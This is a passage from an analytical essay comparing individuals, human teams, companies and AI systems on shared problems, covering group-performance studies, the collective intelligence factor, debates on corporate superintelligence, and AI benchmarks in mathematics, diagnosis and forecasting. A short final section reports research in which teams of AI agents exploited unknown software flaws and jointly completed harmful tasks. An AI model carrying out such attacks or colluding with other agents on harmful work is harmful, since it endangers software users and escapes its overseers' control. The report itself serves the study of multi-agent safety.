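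Five groups are too few to settle it, though. Even if each person had a 13% chance of success, there would be a 5% chance that all 21 individuals failed, and a group of four would have a 43% chance of succeeding without any pooling. Lorge and Solomon also had to guess how many people could do each stage, and chose figures that reproduced Shaw's results. Two further problems in Shaw's study, which nobody solved, provide better evidence for cooperation. AI Impacts reports that most of the suggestions the groups rejected on these problems were wrong, and that usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

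A group of four has four times as many working hours as one person, so a fairer test compares it with the best of four people working separately. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) made this comparison in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, using problems in which people had to infer a hidden rule. The groups were only as good as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, but as good as the best at avoiding implausible ones. With more time, they also matched the best individual at finding the correct rule. A group may therefore need extra time to do as well as its best member.

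Laughlin and three other colleagues later found a task on which groups did better than that. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stand for ten numbers in a secret code. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum such as A + B, receive the answer in letters, guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. Jarrett (2006) reports in *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* that 760 students took part, alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five cracked the code in fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they used more complex sums. Pairs did no better than the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three.

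A separate team, Wiley and Jensen (2006), also found in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* that groups of three beat the best individuals at decoding letters into numbers. These tasks suit groups because feedback soon exposes wrong guesses and good ideas are easy to demonstrate. Individuals could also crack the codes, but more slowly, so groups solve more of them only when the number of trials is limited.

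Results from older experiments are more mixed. AI Impacts lists one from 1952 in which groups beat individuals at twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In another, from 1938, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. People solving a crossword can each fill in words without disturbing the others, whereas someone making one has to fit every word to the rest.

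### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played an internet game against a team that anyone could join, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team, called the World, had a day to vote on each move, and the most popular choice was played. Four young players recommended moves, and people posted a lot of analysis on a public message board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

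The World played far better than a typical voter could have. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, it always chose the move recommended by Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who gathered and checked the analysis from the message board, rather than relying on a count of independent opinions, as in the example of the alloys. Although the moves of a game must be chosen one after another, the work of choosing each move can be divided, so volunteers could examine different continuations at the same time. When Krush's recommendation for move 58 reached the site late, the voters chose a move that lost quickly.

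Krush, the World's main coordinator, was rated more than 400 points below Kasparov, so she would be expected to score less than 10% of the points against him. The World came close to a draw, which suggests that it was stronger than she was. But she had never played Kasparov under the same conditions, with a day for each move and chess programs to help. Kasparov also read the World's public discussions during the game. One game with no comparison group can show that a crowd can organise itself well, but it gives little idea of how often crowds do.

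### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 positions lie in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A searcher has three step sizes between 1 and 12, such as 2, 7 and 11. It tries its steps in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, whenever one searcher gets stuck, the next continues from the same position. Ten searchers chosen at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten that had done best alone reached about 92.6. The best searchers had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

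Hong and Page also presented a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group almost certainly beats an equally large group of the best searchers from a still larger pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the assumptions make this result trivial. They guarantee that for every dead end the pool contains somebody who can escape it, so a large enough random group always finds the best solution. The group of the best searchers consists of copies of a single searcher, who by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also found an error in the theorem as stated, and argued that Hong and Page's simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

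Her criticism of the theorem is convincing, but a weaker version of the claim still holds. Suppose a problem has ten dead ends and the best searcher can escape nine. Ten copies of that searcher still escape only nine, but two weaker searchers who each escape a different five can together escape all ten. Similarly, a team that already has an excellent aerodynamicist may gain more from a mediocre lawyer than from a second excellent aerodynamicist.

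How often diverse groups do better depends on the problem. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues made the values in the simulation less random, so that neighbouring positions had more similar values. Groups of the best searchers could then beat random ones. In a completely random landscape, a searcher that does well has mostly been lucky and has little expertise to carry over to the next problem. All of these searchers can also tell at once whether a new position is better, while engineers choosing between two wing designs often can't tell which is better.

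### A general factor of group performance

One could compare groups by a single score, much as the *g* factor allows for people, if the same groups did well on all kinds of problems. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for such a factor in groups drawn from 699 people. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in results in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as in individual intelligence tests. In the first study, a group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it then played draughts against a computer.

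Across both studies, the group factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on reading emotions. These are correlations, so they do not show that making people take turns would improve a group's results.

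In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of how groups perform across many tasks. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé argued that a team's success depends on too many things for one factor to explain much of it, including leadership, communication and decision-making skills. Woolley, Kim and Malone defended the factor in a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

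Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skills did. This is by far the largest body of evidence for the factor, but Woolley was one of the researchers, and all the data came from their own set of tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, criticise the analysis for leaving out studies by other researchers, most of which reached different conclusions.

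An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), shows how much this selection could matter. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed at least in part. Across 857 groups, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, half the figure for draughts. Members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06 with performance in the five samples that measured it, but three earlier meta-analyses had put that figure at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Most put two to six people together for no more than an hour or two, which is a poor model of a firm whose staff have worked together for years.

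Newer work suggests there may be several factors. In a 2024 study of 85 students in 29 groups, Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors, roughly acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, fitted the results better than one. They also cite a comparison by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, but several for tasks such as planning and creative work. A group that is good at puzzles may therefore be only average at planning.

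*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a general factor sits above three narrower ones: collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model fitted better than the alternatives tested, especially for established groups that had had time to learn to work together. But the data came from the same 1,356 groups as the 2021 analysis, so the general factor still needs an independent test on new groups.

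## Whether companies are already more intelligent than people

Some writers think that large companies, with their thousands of employees and buildings full of computers, already exceed human intelligence. Others think a firm is rarely much cleverer than its cleverest employee. The two sides often have different problems in mind, so they disagree less than they seem to.

### Two problem classes for one firm

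In the post *Intelligence explosion in organizations*, Benthall argues that many organisations are already more intelligent than a human. He thinks a company should be judged only on the skills relevant to its goals, and he counts its computers as part of it. One of his examples is the American pharmacy chain CVS. It records customers' loyalty-card purchases and searches the data for patterns that help it set prices and stock its shelves, which no individual could do.

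Benthall was disagreeing with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser defined a superhuman agent as one at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals, from proving theorems and playing chess to composing music and manipulating others. He accepted that some companies beat the median person at particular things, such as digging oil wells. But he thought only a very odd company would beat the best human, or even the median one, at everything people do.

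Benthall and Muehlhauser can both be right about the same firm because they consider different classes of problems. Benthall's class contains the problems that arise in pursuing the firm's goals, and Muehlhauser's contains everything people can do with their brains. An aircraft maker, for example, can solve every problem in designing and selling aircraft that a film composer can, and far more. Across all human skills, however, the two are incomparable, because the composer can write a score that nobody at the firm could match. Muehlhauser replied that he had only stipulated a definition and did not want to argue about it.

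His remark about the median human is less convincing. The comparison concerns what companies could do if asked, even though they seldom compose music. An aircraft maker with 10,000 employees almost certainly has a few who write songs, and only one of them has to be better than the median person. Few individuals would meet Muehlhauser's standard either. If ten skills were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median at all ten. Real skills tend to go together, so the real proportion is higher, but most clever people are still below average at something.

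### The thermostat test

Benthall's rule judges each solver by its own goals. Under this rule, strangely, a thermostat is as intelligent as its task allows, while an aircraft maker that delivers a good airliner two years late is not. The thermostat's only goal, if it has one, is to keep a room at 20 degrees, so its only problem is to tell whether the room is colder than that, and it reliably does. It would even count as superhuman, because people can't feel that the temperature has just fallen by half a degree.

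One commenter on Benthall's post made a similar objection about the chess computer Deep Blue, whose only goal is to win at chess and whose method works for nothing else. Benthall answered that maintaining skills takes resources, so even a general intelligence would drop the ones its goals did not require. That may be true, but it would then solve fewer problems and should score lower on a measure of intelligence.

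The difficulty goes away if both solvers face the same problems. A person with a thermometer can tell whether a room is below 20 degrees, and can do countless things that a thermostat cannot. Benthall's rule is still a sensible way to choose a class of problems. An airline has no reason to care whether an aircraft maker can write music, so it can leave music out, as long as it tests every other candidate on the same list. The list also needs to be long enough for the comparison to be meaningful. An aircraft maker's goals require forecasts, contracts, negotiating plans and thousands of designs, so outperforming people on all of them is a much larger achievement than the thermostat's.

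But whoever chooses the class of problems can decide the result. The composer is better than the aircraft maker at the problems that come up in scoring films, so by Benthall's reasoning the composer could claim to be more intelligent than a corporation.

### Companies as agents

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) argues that large corporations are intelligent agents in their own right. Kuipers follows a leading AI textbook, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A corporation has goals and makes plans to achieve them. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports, and most of it in the minds and skills of its members. It is also distinct from even its most powerful member. Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would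 have been impossible if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

This is a good reason to treat a firm as a single solver, but it doesn't show that the firm is a capable one. A thermostat also senses its surroundings and acts on them, and Kuipers suggests that Apple was unwise to fire Jobs. He also thinks that corporations lack imagination, the ability to picture something that does not exist yet, and that individuals are far ahead of them in this. His example is Jobs's gift for envisioning new products. But Apple could use that gift to design products while Jobs worked there, and lost it when it fired him. Some of what a firm can do may therefore depend on one person and be lost when that person leaves.

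### Work that splits up and work that does not

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky argues against calling companies superintelligent. He accepts that companies far exceed individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. For example, the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than the best any one of its engineers could design. He thinks companies do other work about as well as a good human, or worse. If a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not have played much better than that player and would have lost to the world champion.

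His other example is the game Kasparov won against the World. It fits his argument less well because the World seems to have played better than its main coordinator could have alone.

Whether the Go example holds depends on the year. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. DeepMind's staff could not have beaten Lee by discussing the moves, but if a firm's software counts as part of the firm, a company had overtaken the best humans at a game that cannot be divided into separate tasks for different people. The Arbital entry is therefore right about what employees can achieve by pooling their judgement, but it underestimates what a firm can achieve in a few years by building tools.

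Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, avoids this complication by assuming that companies use no AI. His conclusions are close to Yudkowsky's. SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer, but several fairly good players sharing control of one army in the strategy game StarCraft will lose to one very good player.

Miles also considers tasks that consist of having a good idea. In his model, the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A team collects one idea from each member and uses the best. In his simulation, the best idea averages about 125 for a team of 100 and about 135 for a team of 1,000. With a standard deviation of 20, these averages should be about 150 and 165. His figures fit a standard deviation of about 10. In either case, the last 900 people add much less than the first 100, and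 the team's best idea is always one that a single member could have had.

The model assumes that the team can tell which idea is best. Miles gives the example of a move AlphaGo made against Lee, which a commentator at first took for a mistake but which turned out to be nearly decisive. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the managers would have rejected it. Testing can sometimes replace judgement, but a company that tests rocket designs by launching them may lose a rocket each time. The difficulty of recognising the best idea matters less when solutions are easy to check; for example, a mathematician can often verify a proof that she could never have found.

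Companies can get a lot done, but they are also slow to react. Miles compares them to posting a disk full of data, which carries far more per day than a slow internet connection but takes days to deliver the first byte. AISafety.info makes the same point with two examples of short time limits. No number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. It also suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. That seems plausible, though nobody can test it. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective one.

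### Better strategies from outside

Yudkowsky's strongest objection is about strategy, or deciding what the company should do next. He writes in the Arbital entry that an individual can often see a better strategy than the one a company is pursuing. He thinks companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and that they often seem worse than their chief executives.

He gives two main reasons. The first is that nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement into a plan that is reliably better than any one of them could make alone. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, combine forecasts in a similar way, but very few companies run one internally, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. The second is that the people in a company have interests of their own. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable plan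 for fear of being personally prosecuted.

A reader's comment on AI Impacts' survey of group performance adds some evidence from the stock market. A company's share price often rises as soon as it corrects a mistake that many traders have recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. Such mistakes continue because the traders have no way to profit from correcting them.

This shows that companies make avoidable mistakes, but not that any particular outsider is a better strategist. If a company has ten possible strategies and 1,000 outsiders each recommend one at random, about 100 will recommend the best one. If the company chooses another, all 100 can later say that they knew better. To count as solving strategy problems that the company cannot, an outsider would have to be reliably right over many decisions, with the same information and time as the company. Some investors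 and employees may well meet that standard, but we cannot tell how many from examples of corporate mistakes.

The claim about employees is easier to believe, because an employee has much of the firm's information. If she has the right plan and the managers ignore it, the firm fails to solve a problem that she has solved.

### Profit per employee

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Benthall that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and cited a magazine article by Lehrer (2010), *A Physicist Solves the City*. The article describes how the physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West studied more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows. But it also reports that a city twice as large has about 15% more economic activity per head, so adding people does not always make each person less productive.

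West blames bureaucracy in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* (2011). He argues that young companies tolerate mavericks and odd ideas, but that this "buzz" starts to fade when they reach 50 to 100 employees. Someone has to handle the taxes and bills, and in his view administration always ends up dominating innovation.

The blog post *Cities are superlinear, companies are not* gives a ratio of 4 to 5 for the growth of net income in companies with 100 to a million employees. If this means that net income is proportional to the number of employees raised to the power 0.8, a company with ten times the employees has 6.3 times the net income, which is 37% less per employee.

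A later analysis, co-authored by West, suggests the opposite. *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies* (Zhang, Kempes and colleagues, 2021) covers 31,553 companies on the US market and 3,160 on the Chinese market, and measures size by assets instead of staff. Its analysis of net income includes only profitable cases. The results imply the following changes when a company has ten times the assets.

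| Quantity | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | × 5.5 | × 4.3 |
| Net income | × 7.1 | × 6.8 |
| Research and development spending | × 5.0 | × 4.1 |
| Net income per employee | × 1.29 | × 1.58 |
| Net income per dollar of assets | × 0.71 | × 0.68 |

On this measure, profit per employee rises with size, while profit per dollar of assets falls. The two findings can both be true. Suppose an oil company and a supermarket chain each have assets of $1 billion and a profit of $50 million, but the oil company has 1,000 employees and the chain has 4,000. They are the same size by assets, but the chain is four times as large by staff and earns a quarter as much per employee. Ranking companies by staff puts those that need many workers near the top, which makes large companies look less productive.

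Benthall asked Gwern what profit per employee had to do with the power of organisations. Gwern answered that companies exist to make profit, so either they are not very good at it or they are pursuing something else, and either way they do not look much like a powerful intelligence. Benthall replied that diminishing returns do not mean that a company is failing to reach its goals, and that an AI system might face them too. This seems correct, whichever measure of size is right. A company that makes 6.3 times the profit with ten times the staff is still far better at making profit than the smaller company, and it can be better at this than any individual even if its profit per employee falls as it grows.

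Profit is a poor measure of problem solving. An aircraft maker whose only rival closes can raise its prices and earn more with the same engineers and designs. A university laboratory may solve harder problems than either company and make no profit at all. Profit per employee is an even worse measure, because a solved set belongs to the whole firm. A consultant who works alone may earn ten times as much per employee as an aircraft maker, but cannot design an airliner.

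New employees reduce what a firm can solve only if they stop it from solving something it could solve before. West's account suggests that this happens. If a company of 5,000 rejects unusual designs that it would have tried when it had 30 people, each version of the company can solve problems that the other cannot, so they are incomparable. Profit figures cannot show how common this is. Spending on research and development is a more relevant measure. In Zhang and colleagues' US results, a company with ten times the assets spends about 9% less per employee on it, but five times as much in total. However, spending is only an input, and a firm may get more or less for its money as it grows.

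Gwern also argued that companies do not last, and the magazine strategy+business reports that the half-life of a listed US company is about ten years. A short life limits what a solver can do with a long time budget. But many companies leave the stock market because another company buys them, and their engineers may keep working on the same problems for the new owner.

### One employee, the best employee and everybody else

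An aircraft maker is close to being unambiguously superior to one of its typical employees at ordinary information problems, excluding those that require passwords or other private knowledge, when the time limit is one month. This is because the company can ask the employee about any problem she can solve.

The exceptions come from the firm's own procedures. If the budget is an hour instead of a month, the firm may not find out in time that she is the person to ask. Managers can also overrule her when she is right. If she is right 95% of the time, and they overrule one in ten of her correct answers without correcting any of her mistakes, the firm is right only 85.5% of the time. The firm would then fail to solve a problem that requires a 90% success rate, even though she can solve it alone.

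The firm has less room for error when compared with its best employee. On a problem that cannot be divided among people, such as choosing a move in Go without a computer, the firm can usually do no better than adopt her answer, so the two tie. The firm is better at designing an airliner. It is therefore unambiguously superior to her if its managers recognise her good ideas and act on them. If they often ignore her on strategy, as Yudkowsky expects, the two are incomparable. The firm would still score higher under most weightings of the problems, because she would be better at one kind and the firm at thousands.

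The result is different when the firm is compared with each person in the world. A firm with 10,000 employees drawn at random would almost certainly include somebody with an ability that one person in a thousand has. For an ability that only one person in a million has, the chance is about 1%. About 8,000 people in the world have any given ability that rare, and unless the firm hires one of them or finds another way to do the same work, each can solve a problem that it cannot. But none of them, including the composer, can design an airliner alone, so each is incomparable with the firm, meaning that neither is unambiguously superior to the other.

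## AI systems, individuals and teams tested on the same problems

Companies are hard to test on the same problems as their individual employees, so comparisons between the two rely mostly on reasoning and examples. AI systems are easier to test, and researchers have given them the same mathematics problems, medical cases and forecasting questions as people working alone or in teams.

Most of these studies publish only average scores, not which problems each participant solved. Suppose an AI system solves 80 of 100 problems and a team of people solves 50. The team cannot be unambiguously superior, because it solves fewer problems. But it may have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 problems the AI system missed. In general, if the AI system solves a share *a* of the problems and the people solve a smaller share *b*, the share that only the people solve can be anything from zero to *b*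 or 1 − *a*, whichever is less. The AI system is unambiguously superior only if that share is zero, and checking this requires the results for each problem.

### Mathematics

A 2025 contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared the results of human teams and OpenAI's o4-mini, a strong model at the time, on each problem. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the contest. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark, which then consisted of 300 mathematics problems, from undergraduate level up to questions that even Fields Medal winners find hard. Epoch AI chose 23 of the problems and recruited about 40 people, a mixture of exceptional undergraduates and specialists. They worked in eight teams of four or five for four and a half hours, with internet access but no generative AI.

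| Solver | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest to strongest team | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 8 | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem, which could easily be luck. The pooled result, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, is more informative. Together, the eight teams solved every problem that o4-mini solved and three more, so they were unambiguously superior to the model on these 23 problems. In a preliminary test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved exactly the same five problems as o4-mini.

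Pooling the teams' results is a somewhat artificial way to measure a group, though. The teams had eight attempts at each problem while the model had one, and the organisers used the known answers to pick out the correct attempts. A real group of 40 mathematicians would have to recognise the right answer for itself, but it could send each problem to whoever knew most about it. The separate teams could not do this, and none of them had experts in all four of the contest's specialist areas. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score on the contest would be about 20–30%.

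Each team had the equivalent of about 50 minutes of one person's time per problem, whereas o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes. The teams might have done much better with a few more days. The choice of problems helped the teams. Epoch AI wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so it picked problems that needed little background or suited the participants' specialities. It thought AI was very likely already ahead of people on the full collection, which covers more fields than any one person can know.

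Epoch AI estimated how people would score on the full collection by adjusting the results for difficulty. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams pooled. But the same method predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19%, so the estimates are not very reliable.

A year later, AI models could solve much harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, a level of FrontierMath harder than anything in the 2025 contest. 李 (2026) gives a more exact figure of 97.6% in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Tier 4 has 43 problems, and the main scores exclude the two that are public, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 problems out of 41. Later in September 2026, Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to henry (2026) in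 *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Astra would very probably beat any of the eight teams on the 23 problems they were given, but no human team has attempted Tier 4 under the same limits as Astra. A test with known answers also cannot show that AI is superior to people as a whole. Each problem's author knows its solution, so the authors together can solve all of them, and an AI system can at best tie with them.

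Unsolved problems avoid this ceiling. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all still open in August 2026, so people start with a score of zero. AI systems have to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. If an AI system solves even one, it has solved a problem that nobody had solved by that date. But the set can't help determine whether people can solve problems that AI cannot, because it leaves out everything people had already solved.

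### Medical diagnosis

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents (models that can take actions as well as answer questions) act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General practitioners and general internists were right on 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Microsoft estimates that the system also cut the cost of a diagnosis to between a third and a half of the usual amount by avoiding unnecessary tests, so its higher accuracy does not come from ordering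 more tests.

Suppose MAI-DxO and the doctors faced the same cases. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the hard ones, so the doctors could have solved at most 17% that it missed. If the doctors' success on a case were independent of MAI-DxO's, the figure would be 0.36 × 0.17, or 6%, which is about 19 of the 304 cases. For the emergency cases, the upper limit is 20% and the figure assuming independence is 9%. The real figures are probably lower than these independence estimates, because a case that is hard for a doctor is often hard for AI too. The averages don't show whether MAI-DxO was unambiguously superior to the doctors or only solved many more cases.

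The choice of doctors favoured the AI system. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the doctors worked individually, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. If five doctors each had an independent 36% chance of being right, at least one would be right 89% of the time. Shared mistakes and process loss would keep a real team of five generalists below that, though a team of specialists might score higher. The test therefore supports a comparison of MAI-DxO with individual generalists, but not with a hospital.

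The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary medical work than the journal cases, because journals tend to publish unusual ones. Even so, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Unlike a simulated patient, a real one may be unable to answer the system's questions because they are confused, frightened or asleep. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

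### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI programs, which it calls bots. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points more per question than a team of the ten best bots (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots caught up in about a year.

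The individual results are better for people. Four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. If all 284 participants had been equally skilled, we would expect fewer than one professional in the top ten. Many of the bots were presumably weak, but having so many bots gave the best ones an advantage, since the luckiest of many good forecasters is likely to do very well in a single season. The results are fairly strong evidence that some professionals were still better than any single bot.

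AI did better in other contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on its own benchmark in July. In the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete directly, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. This change of mind is some evidence that AI forecasting has improved, but de Neufville works with a company that builds forecasting systems.

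It is hard to define a solved set for forecasts, because a single forecast is rarely right or wrong. If Ana gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and Ben gives 60%, Ana will get the better score if the candidate wins and Ben will if the candidate loses. Two forecasters who often disagree will each do better on some questions, even if one is much more skilled, so comparing them question by question would make almost every pair incomparable. It is more sensible to treat each type of question, such as elections or share prices, as one problem and count it as solved if the forecaster reaches a certain average score. An average across all types does not show whether the professionals are better at elections and the bots at share prices.

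AI forecasts are also much cheaper than those of top human forecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that hiring a team of top forecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He recommends AI for someone who has a small budget and needs a forecast this afternoon, even if the best people are slightly more accurate. But he thinks it is still unclear how well AI does on less usual questions, such as how one election result would change the risk of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because we never find out what would have happened if the other side had won.

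### Product development at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested employees of the household goods maker Procter & Gamble, alone or in pairs, on their normal work, which has no answer key. In 2024 each person or pair spent a day at an online workshop, developing a proposal for, say, a new product or better packaging that would meet a real need of their business unit.

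The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with AI first received an hour of training. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 people and reports the results below, with quality measured in standard deviations above the average for one person without AI. The last column is calculated from these gains, assuming that scores in every group follow a bell curve with the same spread.

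| Arrangement | Proposals | Gain in quality | Chance of beating one person without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 50% |
| Two people | 115 | 0.24 | 57% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 61% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, using half the working hours. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference, probably because the AI supplied some of what the colleague would have. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals.

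These differences are far too small to count as unambiguous superiority. In about four out of ten random pairings, the person without AI would have written the better proposal. AI also made the proposals much longer, and the judges may have given some credit for length.

The experiment did not compare pairs with two people working separately, as fairer studies of human groups do. Assuming again that scores follow a bell curve, the better of two separate proposals would score 0.56 standard deviations above average, more than twice the gain from working together. This overstates the benefit, because someone would have to tell which proposal was better, and part of the variation in scores comes from disagreement among the judges. Even so, a manager with two employees might get a better proposal by having them work separately and choosing between the results.

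The researchers also didn't test AI on its own. GPT-4 might have produced equally good proposals without help, or been useless without a person to choose among its ideas. *The Cybernetic Teammate* has some evidence that choosing mattered, since AI improved the quality of the ideas people came up with but not how well they selected among them. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the same experiment would probably give different figures now.

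### Where AI systems are unreliable

Metaculus's results are the clearest recent evidence in these fields that some professionals still beat every AI system in a contest. Evidence that ordinary people do is harder to find. In research, people may keep an advantage where nobody can score an attempt quickly. *TasteVal* suggested this in a test that withheld the scores from an earlier Claude model, but that evidence is thin.

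There is better evidence that AI systems' abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The two tests have no common scale, so the percentages cannot show that Astra finds using a computer harder than mathematics. But it would be surprising if a research mathematician failed more than a quarter of their office tasks. OpenAI gives no human score for the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so the result doesn't show that people do better at them.

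The strongest model also varies with the problem. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, and also led in mathematics. In software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A person who beats Astra at a programming problem has therefore not necessarily beaten every AI system, because Fable 5.1 may solve it.

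An average score can also hide how a system fails. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers one in ten questions about the practical details of voting. If it makes occasional random errors on every question, a voter can catch many of them by asking again. But asking again won't help if the chatbot always fails on the same few questions, such as those about a deadline that has recently changed.

Such an error rate would not show that people are better at answering these questions unless people were tested on them too. An ordinary voter relying on memory might be wrong far more often than one time in ten. A local election office should almost always be right, but partly because it decides where the polling stations are and doesn't have to work it out. This advantage is like Maria's in knowing her own password, except that the office publishes the information and a chatbot could look it up.

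Evidence about firms is even scarcer. The human groups in the mathematics contest and the Procter & Gamble experiment had at most five members, and the forecasting team had ten, whereas an aircraft maker needs thousands of people and several years to design an airliner. Giving an AI system the same task with the same money and time would be extremely expensive, and the result might be out of date by the time the test ended.

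### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also work in teams. Like a human group, a team of agents can solve more than a single agent if its members divide the work or catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which teams of agents exploited previously unknown security flaws in software substantially more often than single agents did. It also cites a case in which two models together completed harmful tasks that neither could reliably complete alone.

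The members' own abilities still matter a great deal. Сизов reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from organising them as a panel. Adding members does not always help. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, it scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals, whereas the ten best bots nearly matched them. Weak forecasters seem to have lowered the large team's score.

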